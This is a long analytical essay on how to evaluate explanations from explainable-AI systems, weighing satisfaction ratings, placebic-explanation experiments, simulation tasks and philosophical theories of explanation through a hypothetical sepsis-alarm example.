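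Hoffman and colleagues summarise the practitioners' agreement with a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when half of the raters support a statement. The average ratio was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates. The researchers cite 0.50 as the critical value but interpret the whole range of averages as reasonably high agreement.

They dropped the statement that the explanation contains irrelevant details, because many practitioners found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement lowered the explanation's score. With the remaining eight, a user who agrees with every statement out of politeness gives the explanation the highest possible score.

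The scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures whether people who score high on one statement also score high on the others. For k statements, alpha equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − V/T), where V is the sum of the variances of the answers to each statement and T is the variance of people's total scores.

Suppose three nurses rate two statements. If they rate both 5, 3 and 1, T is twice V and alpha is 2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1. If they rate the first 5, 3 and 1 and the second 4, 1 and 4, the two sets of ratings are uncorrelated, so T equals V and alpha is 0.

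An alpha of 0.86 is high, but it only means that answers to the statements are correlated. Eight rewordings of "I like this explanation" would probably have an even higher alpha. Hoffman and colleagues don't specify whose answers they used. If they used the practitioners' answers, alpha measures whether people who thought one statement was essential thought the same of the others, which has little to do with whether users are satisfied.

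The researchers tested whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones, using texts about cruise control, hurricane prediction and directions on a phone. Experts wrote the "good" versions, and the researchers wrote the "bad" ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute, gave the good versions an average total score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

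Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but the evidence is weak. They report p < .08, which misses the usual threshold of .05. The printed test statistic, F(1,6) = .455, would give a p-value of about .52. A value of 4.55 would give about .077, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The average of 42.75 is also impossible on the published scale, which has eight statements worth up to 5 points each, for a maximum of 40. The volunteers may have used a longer version.

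The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), omits the practitioners' survey, the alpha and the test with volunteers, so it does not settle these questions. Its version of the scale has seven statements and leaves out the one about when to trust the system. It adds a warning that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

Even a larger test of this kind would be limited because it would validate a scale for receivers' judgements against an expert standard. The experts and researchers decided in advance which texts were good, so the scale passed to the extent that the volunteers agreed with them. If the volunteers had preferred the versions deemed bad, the researchers would presumably have blamed the scale rather than the experts.

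The hurricane texts illustrate the risk of relying on ratings. In the good version, computers divide the atmosphere into small regions and calculate how each affects its neighbours, while in the bad version they look up the path that past hurricanes from the same location took most often. The bad version is clear, seems complete and is easy to follow, so a reader who knows nothing about weather forecasting cannot tell that it is wrong. Ratings of the bad explanations had a standard deviation of 11.46, compared with 3.40 for the good ones, so some volunteers were probably quite satisfied with the bad explanations.

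### Placebic explanations in chess

A "placebic" explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the receiver no new information. The idea comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Placebic explanations allow a direct test of ratings, since a good measure of explanation quality should score them below informative ones.

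Shymanski, Brue and Sen ran such a test with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them two tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Participants had up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles.

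During practice, the system recommended the best move after a participant made a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a placebic explanation, and a third also saw an "actionable" one. For one move, the placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which participants already knew, and the actionable explanation was that the pawn forks the king and rook. The researchers wrote all the explanations. No group had help during the test.

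The score for a puzzle was 1 divided by the square root of the number of moves times the number of seconds. Solving a puzzle in two moves and 32 seconds, for example, scored 1/√64 = 0.125. The average scores were:

| Section | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Change | −7.3% | −21.3% | +2.2% |

In the test, the actionable group scored significantly higher than the placebic group (p = .024), but not significantly higher than the group without explanations. During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group without explanations. That advantage disappeared once the recommendations stopped, so good results with an assistant's help don't show that people have learned anything from its explanations.

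Participants then rated nine statements on a seven-point scale, three each for satisfaction with the practice section, satisfaction with the AI agent, and the explanatory power of its explanations. None of these measures differed significantly between the groups. The small differences were even opposite to what was expected, with the actionable explanations rated lowest for explanatory power.

Shymanski and colleagues expected any coherent explanation to raise satisfaction, but their data don't support this either. The researchers suggest that the interface may have annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred whenever a message appeared.

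Before the analysis, the researchers removed test attempts that were incomplete, took more than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 attempts, from 70 participants. The filter removed people who were clicking at random, but also people who tried and failed, so the performance scores mostly measure how efficiently successful participants solved the puzzles. With about 30 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a real difference in satisfaction ratings.

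### Placebic explanations and retirement benefits

A second, larger study by the same researchers, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), tested for equality directly. Its 189 participants, 63 in each group, decided when invented people should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Claiming later increases the monthly payment but leaves fewer years to receive it. Participants were given each person's lifespan, marital status and benefit amount, and tried to choose the age that would maximise the total payout. The researchers took the correct answers from an online calculator.

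After each of ten practice scenarios, all participants saw the best claiming ages and their own errors. Two groups also got explanations. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 brings the most benefits in the long run. The actionable explanation was that the person will live long and should therefore wait for larger payments. The test had ten more scenarios, with bonus payments for accuracy and no explanations.

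| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.95 | 2.52 |

The actionable group made significantly smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025). It also earned significantly larger bonuses than the group without explanations (p = .036), but its errors were not significantly smaller than that group's (p = .073). The effect was modest, since even the actionable group was off by an average of two and a half years out of a possible eight.

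An ordinary test can miss a real difference if there are too few participants, so the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. With a limit of half a year, the placebic group's performance was equivalent to that of the group without explanations (p = .036). With a limit of half a point on the seven-point scale, the placebic and actionable groups' satisfaction with the agent was equivalent (p = .048).

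This is stronger evidence against satisfaction ratings than the chess study provides, but it applies mainly to one of the three ratings. Two of the three statements about satisfaction with the agent are about enjoying the agent and enjoying the collaboration. People can reasonably enjoy two agents equally even if only one teaches them anything. The study did not test Hoffman's scale, which has more specific statements about qualities such as sufficient detail and usefulness.

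The statements about explanatory power are closer to the question, since one of them is that the explanations gave helpful insight for future scenarios. The researchers could establish neither a difference between the groups on this rating (p = .091) nor an equivalence (p = .416). The actionable explanations scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher, and a study with 63 people per group would often miss a true difference of that size.

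Ratings of satisfaction with the practice section and of explanatory power also correlated with test error (−0.39 and −0.32), so people who made smaller errors tended to give higher ratings. Satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with test error (−0.07). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people rate explanations highly when they themselves do well, whatever the quality of the explanations. This is plausible because participants saw each error and bonus during the test and answered the questionnaire afterwards, so those who knew they had done well may have credited the explanations. But the correlations would also appear if some participants learned more from the explanations than others and rated them accordingly. Collecting the ratings before the test would help to separate these possibilities.

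Both studies are evidence against using ratings alone, but not against testing receivers, since the results that exposed the placebic explanations also came from receivers. Rosenfeld's worry that users may approve of an explanation unrelated to the system is a good reason to distrust their approval, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a test with correct answers.

The studies don't show how false explanations affect receivers' ratings or task results. Shymanski and colleagues deliberately excluded false explanations and used placebic ones that were true but uninformative. Explanation A in the sepsis hospital gives the nurse specific but wrong information. She may well find it more satisfying than a placebic explanation, and it could harm her performance, whereas a placebic explanation would only fail to improve it.

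Hardly any participants in the Social Security study considered themselves experts on the subject. Shymanski and colleagues point to evidence that experts in the task give more informative ratings. The sepsis specialist might therefore notice an empty explanation that a new nurse would accept, but expertise in sepsis would not help the specialist notice that explanation A misdescribes the model.

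### What receivers expect and what they think they understand

Ratings may also depend on whether an explanation contains what the receiver expected. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people looked at photographs of ten well-known animals. For each photograph, they saw up to six heatmaps from three methods explaining how a network had recognised the animal, and chose up to two as the best. They had also indicated which parts of each animal they considered most important for recognising it.

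A method called ProtoPNet received the most points overall, 1,045 against 763 for ACE and 643 for RISE. Preferences correlated with the features respondents expected, such as the stripes of tigers and zebras for ProtoPNet and the elephant's trunk for ACE. Respondents who had used explanation methods before tended to prefer ProtoPNet, while those without that experience preferred ACE.

The respondents had in effect supplied a list of relevant features, like the sepsis specialist's, and then favoured explanations that matched it, so their choices have the same weakness as an overlap score. The preferred heatmaps may also have been the most faithful, since a network that recognises zebras probably does use the stripes, but the survey did not test this. If the network had relied on the background grass, respondents might still have preferred a heatmap that showed the stripes. Stefanowski concludes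 that evaluations with people need careful planning, including a pilot study, and should not consist of simple satisfaction questionnaires.

People can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations of single predictions gave users, especially those without expertise in the subject, an illusion of understanding. Users rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on how the system worked.

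An evaluator can use this effect by collecting the rating twice, before and after the test. Suppose the nurse first rates her understanding of the sepsis model as 6 out of 7. She then tries to predict what the alarm will do for several patients, finds that she can't, and lowers her rating to 3. The first rating overstated her understanding, and a study that collected only that rating would have reported the explanation as a success. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends something similar, noting that people who overestimate their understanding of a complex system can correct this by putting their reasoning into words.

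### Predicting what the sepsis alarm will do

A simulation task counts the nurse's correct predictions of the model's output instead of asking how well she thinks she understands the model. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines an explanation as useful to the extent that it lets the receiver predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. The chess and Social Security studies also used simulation tasks, but the system's answers were always correct, so predicting the system was the same task as solving the problem. The sepsis model makes mistakes, so the nurse can know a lot about sepsis and still predict the alarm badly.

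Take the patient whose risk score is 0.75, and suppose the alarm goes off at 0.6 or above. The nurse has read explanation A, which names temperature, heart rate and lactate. The evaluator changes the patient's record in four ways and asks her each time whether the alarm would still go off:

| Change to the record | Prediction from explanation A | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and heart rate become typical | Alarm stops | Score stays at 0.75, so the alarm continues |
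| The patient moves to a typical ward | Alarm continues | Score falls to 0.50, so the alarm stops |
| Lactate becomes typical | Alarm stops | Score falls to 0.45, so the alarm stops |
| The time of the blood test changes | Alarm continues | Score stays at 0.75, so the alarm continues |

Two of the four predictions are wrong. A nurse who had read explanation B and knew what the ward code meant could get all four right. The errors also matter for patients. A patient might have a high fever and a racing heart but a normal lactate level, and be on a ward with few past cases. A nurse who believes explanation A will expect the alarm to go off. When it doesn't, she may conclude that the model used the fever and heart rate and found no danger, although it uses neither.

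The number of correct predictions can overstate an explanation's effect, because a receiver can make some of them without any explanation. A nurse who has seen neither explanation would probably assume that the alarm responds to medical signs, and so make the same four predictions as a reader of A. The effect of A is then 2/4 − 2/4 = 0, because A only repeats what the nurse already believed. The effect of B is 4/4 − 2/4 = 1/2.

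The choice of test cases matters just as much. Fever, a fast heart rate and high lactate often occur together in real patients, and the sickest patients may be on the wards with the most past cases. A reader of explanation A could then predict most alarms correctly while misunderstanding the model. AXE has the same limitation, since it also uses only realistic cases. The evaluator can expose the error only by including patients for whom the two explanations lead to different predictions.

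Changed inputs like those in the table are one way to do this. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses them to test language models' explanations of their own answers. Both human users and language models make the predictions. Writing changed inputs by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to generate them.

Outside XAI, too, people can predict a system's behaviour correctly while misunderstanding how it works. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a 1988 study in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. In another study, how well people diagrammed a system did not match how well they predicted its behaviour. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method, and asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it. In the sepsis example,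 a nurse who correctly predicted an alarm but gave the reason as "because of the fever" would show that she misunderstood the model.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* follows earlier work in describing simulation as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model turns the explanation into predictions. Selbæk and Hammer's metric does this with a fixed formula. Involving a person adds information, because the score then depends on whether someone can use the explanation as well as on whether it is true, but it also makes a low score harder to interpret. If the nurse fails with explanation B because she mistakes the ward code for a medical code, the result looks the same as if B were false. Stumpf and colleagues recommend checking an explanation against the model before involving users. If it passes, the evaluator can look for the cause of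 a poor result in how the explanation is presented or in what the receiver knows.

### Finding errors and making decisions

A simulation task that asks nurses to predict what an alarm will do is a proxy for their real task, and an explanation could help with one and not the other. Shymanski and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2020) argue that neither ratings nor tests of how well people understand a system are good predictors of whether explanations help people and AI systems work together. Buçinca and colleagues recommend measuring the team's performance instead.

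For the nurse, this would mean measuring how often she calls the doctor when she should. *Explainability in Focus* lists several ways to record such behaviour. In one, people give their own answer, see the system's recommendation and then give a final answer. The "switch rate" is how often they adopt the recommendation when it differs from their first answer.

An evaluator has to calculate the switch rate separately for cases in which the model is right and cases in which it is wrong, because a high overall rate can include switches to wrong answers. Suppose the nurse and the model disagree about 20 patients, and the model is right about 12 of them and the nurse about the other 8. If she always switches, her switch rate is 100% and she is wrong about 8 patients. If she switches only for the 12, her rate is 60% and she is right about all 20.

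A study of whether explanations help people detect a model's errors has to include enough errors. The seminar's participants sketched a study in which medical experts review 20 images of tumours or skin lesions. They advised making the model wrong on 3 of them, because frequent mistakes would quickly destroy the experts' trust. But an expert who accepted every answer without looking at the explanations would still be right 85% of the time. Each expert also sees only three errors, so the study needs many experts to estimate how often an explanation helps someone find one. The sketch includes a comparison group that corrects the model without explanations, to isolate their effect.

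Team performance can also improve simply because an explanation is persuasive. Suppose again that the model is right in 80% of cases and a physician in 70%. A placebic explanation that persuades the physician to accept every answer would raise their joint accuracy from 70% to 80% without giving the physician any information. The placebic group may have done better in the chess practice section for a similar reason. Accuracy above 80% would be stronger evidence that an explanation is informative, because the physician can reach it only by rejecting some of the wrong answers while keeping enough of the right ones.

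Conversely, a good explanation may not improve decisions. If the hospital's rules require the nurse to call a doctor at every alarm, she will make the same decisions whichever explanation she reads. A simulation task could still show that explanation B taught her more about the model than A did.

Ratings can answer questions that these tasks don't. *Measures for explainable AI* points out that people may adopt a system because they are satisfied with shallow explanations. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the explanations are good, but a hospital that wants to know whether its nurses will read them must consider it. A nurse can also report that an explanation is too long to read during an emergency or doesn't help her decide what to do, problems that a wrong prediction would not reveal.

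### Replacing receivers with models

The main practical objection to receiver tests is that they are hard to run on a large scale. The Social Security study needed 189 people to compare two styles of explanation for one task, whereas T-FIX scored thousands of explanations automatically. *Position: We can measure XAI explanations better with templates* (2020) argued that satisfaction methods work for one or a few explanations, but that larger evaluations require judgements of goodness, which don't involve users.

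Many researchers keep the simulation task but have a model make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one "agent model" with explanations and another without, then compares how well they predict the original model's outputs. To compare types of explanation fairly, it exposes the agent for each type to the same number of different words. The paper justifies using an agent in place of people by citing an earlier positive correlation between such scores and human evaluations of how useful explanations are. If those evaluations were only ratings, the correlation would not show that the agent's performance predicts people's.

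*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises a more basic problem, which is that a language model standing in for the receiver can ignore the explanation and predict from what it already knows about the task. Given a patient's record, such a model might predict an alarm because the patient looks septic, whether it had read explanation A, explanation B or neither. The measured difference between the two explanations would then be close to zero even if they affected a nurse very differently. People also neglect instructions and fall back on what they know, but not necessarily in the same cases or to the same extent. In anonymised tests, an explanation may also score too highly because it helps the simulator recover the hidden labels.

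These faults also affect attempts to find which automatic metrics predict usefulness. *ConSim* (2025) uses rank correlation to compare eleven metrics of complexity and faithfulness with simulation accuracy. This is the right kind of comparison because it could identify easily computed metrics that rank explanations in the same order as the more demanding simulation test. But an automated predictor performs the simulation, so even a perfect correlation would only show that a metric matches that predictor's results. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) had already listed the mismatch between automatic scores and users' perceptions among the field's main faults, along with merging several qualities into a single score.

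To test whether a metric can stand in for the nurse, researchers would have to score a range of explanations with it, give the same explanations to nurses, and correlate the scores with the nurses' results. The range should include false explanations that sound medical, such as explanation A, and true ones that are hard to use. If the test only required separating informative explanations from empty ones, a metric could pass without being able to detect false or hard-to-use explanations.

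For part of such a study, *Measures for explainable AI* suggests examining in detail the mental models of a representative group of 10 to 12 participants. If the participants with the most accurate mental models also perform best, later studies of the same task can measure performance alone. The paper presents this link as an assumption to test, and a group of 12 could reveal the link only if it is strong.

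## Whether a good explanation is good only for someone

Explanation B can help a specialist who knows what a ward code is and mislead a nurse who doesn't, though it is equally true of the model for both. It could be a good explanation that the nurse failed to use, or one that is good for the specialist and bad for the nurse. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about which description is right, mostly when discussing explanations of natural events.

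### Explanation as a relation between facts

In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing a description of it from general laws and particular conditions. Wesley Salmon presents their schema in his history of the debate, *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989). For example, someone puts rock salt in a Bunsen flame, rock salt is a sodium compound, and all sodium compounds turn Bunsen flames yellow, so the flame turns yellow. The schema doesn't include a listener, and the validity of the deduction doesn't depend on who receives it.

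On Hempel's account, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a later part of the same history, objects that some events are improbable even for people who know the laws. An unstable atom, for example, may decay at a moment when it was unlikely to. Salmon therefore prefers the "ontic" view, on which explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causes and regularities of the world. Alberto Coffa went further, holding that whatever produced an event is its explanation, whether or not anyone ever discovers it. On his view, the bacteria that made people ill at a Philadelphia convention in 1976 explained the illness before anyone had identified them.

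These philosophers know that explanations have audiences, but they regard this as a fact about communication. Hempel, for example, recognised that people usually leave out what the questioner already knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes Michael Strevens, who compares a philosopher studying communicative conventions to an astronomer studying atmospheric distortion to see the stars more clearly.

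If Coffa's view were applied strictly to a neural network, the explanation of an output would be the whole computation that produced it. A printout of every weight and intermediate value would describe that computation perfectly, but nobody could use it. XAI researchers already depart from Coffa's view when they define an explanation as something a human can understand.

### Explanation as an answer to a question

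Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, starts from the audience. An explanation, he argues, is an answer to a why-question, and the context determines which question someone is asking. In Salmon's summary of the theory, a question has three parts:

- The topic is the fact to be explained.
- The contrast class is a set of alternatives, of which only the topic is true.
- The relevance relation is the relation that an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives, such as that of cause to effect.

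Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, why he ate it instead of throwing it away, or why he ate the apple and not a pear. The words and the topic are the same, but the right answer differs because the contrast class does.

The same applies to the sepsis alarm. If the nurse asks why it went off for this patient and not for the man in the next bed, whose lactate is normal, the answer is lactate, because both patients are on the same ward. If she asks why it did not go off for a woman on another ward with equally high lactate, the answer is the ward code. Both answers are true of the same model. In a perturbation test, the replacement values serve as the contrast class, so an evaluator testing an answer to the nurse's question has to know which patient she is comparing this one with.

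Van Fraassen uses a story to argue that context can reverse the direction of an explanation. A guest asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over his host's terrace, and the host explains the shadow by the tower's height. A maid later tells the guest that the host built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace every evening, because he had first declared his love there to a woman he later killed. In this context, the shadow seems to explain the height. Salmon replies that the host's earlier *desire* for a long shadow explains the height, and that effects never explain their causes. But he still needs the context to determine which cause the guest is asking about.

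Two other pragmatic theories give the audience a different role. Peter Achinstein treats explaining as an act intended to make something understandable. A physician who says "He drank too much last night" may be explaining John's headache, while John's wife may use the same words to criticise him. Peter Gärdenfors treats an explanation as information that would have made the fact being explained less surprising to someone who did not yet know it.

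Harding and colleagues test Gärdenfors's criterion on a well-known example, in which a man who takes birth control pills does not become pregnant. Learning about the pills could make this less surprising to someone who doesn't know that the man cannot become pregnant, but the pills do not explain it. This is a problem for any metric that rewards an explanation for making the output seem less surprising. A nurse who believes that fever sets off the alarm would find the alarm less surprising after hearing that the patient has a fever, even though the model ignores temperature.

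### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Salmon pointed out that van Fraassen's theory puts no formal restriction on the relevance relation. For any fact that needs explaining and any true statement A, however unrelated, one can define a relation that holds only between A and that fact with its contrast class. A then bears the required relation to the fact, so "because A" counts as an explanation.

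Their example is the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, with astral influence as the relevance relation. The answer is a true description of the sky at his birth. Van Fraassen has three criteria for evaluating answers, and Salmon argues that this one does well on all of them:

1. The answer is probable given what we know, since astronomers have good records of the sky.
2. It favours the topic over the alternatives, because an ingenious astrologer can derive that date from it.
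3. No rival answer makes it irrelevant, because in astrology nothing overrides the sky at birth.

Van Fraassen did not intend his theory to allow astrological explanations, since he wrote that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can make it relevant to an explanation. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, defends him by arguing that Kitcher and Salmon misunderstand the role of context in the theory. If the context includes accepted science, astral influence presumably never counts as relevant.

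This stops the theory from counting astrology as explanation, but accepted science rules astrology out, rather than the questioner's interests. Salmon and Kitcher (1997), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, a reprint of their article, present this as a dilemma. Either anything can explain anything, or van Fraassen must add constraints and so accept that theories have an objective virtue beyond fitting what we observe, which he would reject.

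The obvious constraints have problems of their own. Requiring an explanation to entail the topic is too permissive. We can deduce that Horace is bald from the facts that he is on the school board and that all its members are bald, and we can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but neither deduction explains its conclusion. Requiring an explanation to raise the topic's probability has a different problem. Whoever asks why something happened already knows that it did, so its probability is already 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore sets aside part of what the questioner knows, but he needs a rule for which part. Even with such a rule, a sincere believer in astrology would find Kennedy's death more probable after hearing the positions of the stars and planets, so an astrological answer would meet the constraint.

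A satisfaction rating has the same gap as the unconstrained relevance relation. If only the receiver's approval decides which reasons are relevant, a nurse who believes that fever drives the alarm can give "because of the fever" top marks even if temperature has no effect on it. Requiring reasons to be causally relevant would rule out that explanation. Causal relevance is easier to establish for a model than for most natural events, because an evaluator can change the temperature in a patient's record and run the model again.

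### What Bob learns from Alice

Harding and colleagues build a pragmatic theory of explanation with causation as the constraint. In their main example, Alice comes back from a work trip and Bob asks why she is so tanned. She replies, "I was just in Rome!"

Their model has three possible contributors: whether Alice was in Rome, whether it was sunny there, and whether she went to a tanning salon. She gets a tan if she was in Rome and it was sunny, or if she went to the salon. Bob knows this, and he can see the tan, which leaves five possible situations:

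| In Rome | Sunny in Rome | Went to a salon | Is "because I was in Rome" true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Because I was in Rome" is true only where being in Rome actually caused the tan. This includes the last row, even though the salon would have tanned her anyway, because Rome would have made the difference if she had skipped the salon. Harding and colleagues don't commit to an exact theory of causation, but the theory must treat both Rome and the salon as genuine causes in a case like this.

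Bob then rules out the situations in which Alice's message m is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. For a situation w, P(w | m) is proportional to Prior(w) when m is true in w, and is 0 otherwise.

Suppose Bob considers all five situations equally likely. Before Alice answers, the probability that it was sunny in Rome is 3/5. If she mentioned that she had been in Rome without offering it as an explanation, three situations would remain and the probability of sun would be 2/3. As an answer to his question, her remark means "because I was in Rome". That leaves two situations, both sunny, so Bob can conclude with probability 1 that it was sunny, even though Alice didn't mention the weather.

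What Bob learns from the answer depends on what he already believes. If he knows that Alice was in Rome and that it was sunny, the answer is true in both situations he still considers possible, so he learns nothing from its literal meaning. If he has read that it rained in Rome all week, the answer is false in every situation he considers possible, so he must doubt either Alice or the weather report. But whether the answer is true depends only on which row describes the world, not on what Bob believes.

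### Halpern and Pearl's stricter definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already defined explanation relative to what someone knows. As Harding and colleagues report the definition, a set of facts X explains a known outcome if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome is true in every situation the person considers possible.
2. X is an actual cause of the outcome in every one of those situations in which X is true.
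3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.
4. X is false in at least one of those situations, so the person doesn't already know it.

Harding and colleagues accept only the first. Alice's answer shows why the second is too strict. In the third row of the table, she was in Rome but it rained, and she got her tan from the salon. Bob considers this possible, so "I was in Rome" fails the condition, even though it is an ordinary explanation. The answer rules this row out, which is how he learns that it was sunny.

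They argue against the fourth condition with a case in which Bob arrives late for a meeting and finds Charlie cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause, but wonders whether Charlie is also upset about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time to mention only one cause and says, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that, but he can infer that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had. He therefore need not apologise for it.

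This inference works because Alice knows the facts and wants to help, which Harding and colleagues assume in all their examples. An attribution method has no such intention, but its users may read its output as if it had. A nurse who reads only "because lactate is high" may conclude that nothing else mattered. The explanation would be true, but her conclusion would be false because the alarm also depended on the ward code.

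### How usefulness enters

The update determines what Bob believes after hearing an explanation. To score the explanation, Harding and colleagues add a decision that he faces. Its goodness is the reward he can expect in the actual situation from acting on his new beliefs, minus the reward he could have expected from acting on his old ones. A positive value means that the explanation helped him, and a negative value means that silence would have been better. (In the full model, Bob also takes into account why Alice chose those words, as he does with the birthday, and Alice weighs the effort that a message costs.)

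They illustrate this with a thatched house that burned down during a drought. Bob knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch alone matters, drought alone matters, both are needed, or either is enough. Both are actually needed. Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0, and keeping it is worth −1 if thatch causes fires and +1 if it doesn't.

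Alice can truthfully cite either cause, and each statement rules out one of the four possibilities. Harding and colleagues conclude that the thatch is the better cause to cite, because Bob's decision depends on it. Citing the drought would also move Bob further from the truth about thatch. Before Alice speaks, he thinks there is a 3/4 chance that thatch causes fires. "Because it was thatched" raises this to 1, but "because there was a drought" lowers it to 2/3.

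In their model, people choose better options more often but not always. If Bob takes Alice literally and chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected reward, he replaces the roof 62% of the time with no explanation, 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch, and 58% of the time after hearing about the drought. The statement about the drought therefore has a goodness of about −0.04, so it is slightly worse than no explanation. A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases, and neither statement would help him. A faithfulness test could not distinguish the two statements, because both are true.

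Harding and colleagues use the same idea to interpret an example by the philosopher Norwood Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician cites bleeding as the cause of death, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen took such cases to show that the relevance relation itself varies. Harding and colleagues reply that the relation is causal every time, and that each speaker picks out a different part of the same causal model. Which part is worth citing depends on the decision the audience has to make, such as a jury's verdict or the design of the next carriage.

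For an application to the sepsis alarm, suppose that the patient has sepsis, with a fever, a fast heart rate and high lactate. The alarm went off because of the lactate and the ward code together. Two people want to know why:

- The nurse has seen the test results and is deciding whether to report a fault in the alarm. Reporting is worth 1 if the ward code can set it off and −1 if it can't. She thinks there is a 20% chance that it can.
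- A doctor on the phone is deciding whether to come at once. Coming is worth 1 if the patient has sepsis and −1 if not. The doctor puts the chance of sepsis at 30%, and would put it at 80% after hearing about the lactate and at 70% after hearing about the fever and heart rate. The ward code would not change it.

Doing nothing is worth 0 to both, and each chooses the option with the higher expected value.

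| Explanation | True of the model? | Goodness for the nurse | Goodness for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Because lactate is high | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Because of the ward code | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Because of the fever and fast heart rate | No | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows show how quality can depend on the receiver while truth does not. The third row shows a weakness in the goodness formula, which has no term for truth. The causal meaning of "because" makes the explanation in that row false, but a false explanation that brings the doctor to the bedside scores as well as a true one. A metric based on this formula therefore needs a separate test of whether the explanation is true of the model.

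A wider range of decisions would expose some false explanations without a separate test. Harding and colleagues propose a "manipulation game" for when the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do. The listener chooses one variable to change, and the score is the probability that changing it would change the outcome, averaged over the situations that might arise. Suppose an alarm requires both high lactate and a ward code that can contribute to it. If 10% of patients have high lactate, 40% are on wards with such a code, and the two are independent, then changing the lactate level affects the alarm for the 40% on those wards, and changing the ward code affects it for the 10% with high lactate. Changing the temperature never affects it, so a doctor who acted on the false explanation would score 0.

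The game also predicts that speakers will name the rarer of two causes when an outcome needs both, and the more common one when either is enough. Harding and colleagues cite several experiments in which people do this. For the alarm, however, following this rule means naming lactate, which doesn't help a nurse looking for a fault. A general-purpose measure of usefulness can therefore rank explanations wrongly for a particular receiver, just as a specialist's list can.

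### Receiver-relative quality and the receiver's verdict

Some researchers argue that because the quality of an explanation depends on the receiver, the receiver should judge it. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, hold that evaluating an explanation has more to do with the explainee than with the system explaining. They cite a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman said that his answer had to depend on what the reporter already knew, and that each answer could lead to more questions. The researchers conclude from this that satisfaction with such a dialogue should be the basis for evaluating XAI systems.

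Feynman's exchange with the reporter does not support that conclusion. He needed to know the reporter's background to choose a suitable answer, but the reporter's satisfaction could not show whether the answer was right about magnets. The right dose of a drug likewise depends on the patient's weight, but a pharmacist can calculate it without asking the patient's opinion.

In Harding and colleagues' formula, the doctor acts on their beliefs, but the value of the action depends on the actual situation. Suppose a different patient has a fever and a fast heart rate but no sepsis. When told about these signs, the doctor again thinks there is a 70% chance of sepsis and expects coming to be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, but it is actually worth −1. If asked on the way to the ward, the doctor would call the explanation useful, although its goodness for this doctor is negative.

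A true explanation can also turn out badly by chance. If the patient's lactate is high for some other reason, the explanation "because lactate is high" also brings the doctor unnecessarily. An evaluator should therefore average goodness over many patients. The need to average also makes it harder for a single receiver to judge from experience.

Receivers know better than anyone else what they were trying to decide, what they already knew and how much effort the explanation took to read. Harding and colleagues count effort against an explanation, so two explanations with the same meaning can differ in quality. "The short circuit caused the fire" is normally easier to follow than "the most noteworthy event of the year caused the fire", even if both refer to the same event. But for someone who doesn't know the term "short circuit", the second can be better. The nurse can report that "ward code"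 confused her, but she can't tell by introspection whether the model uses it.

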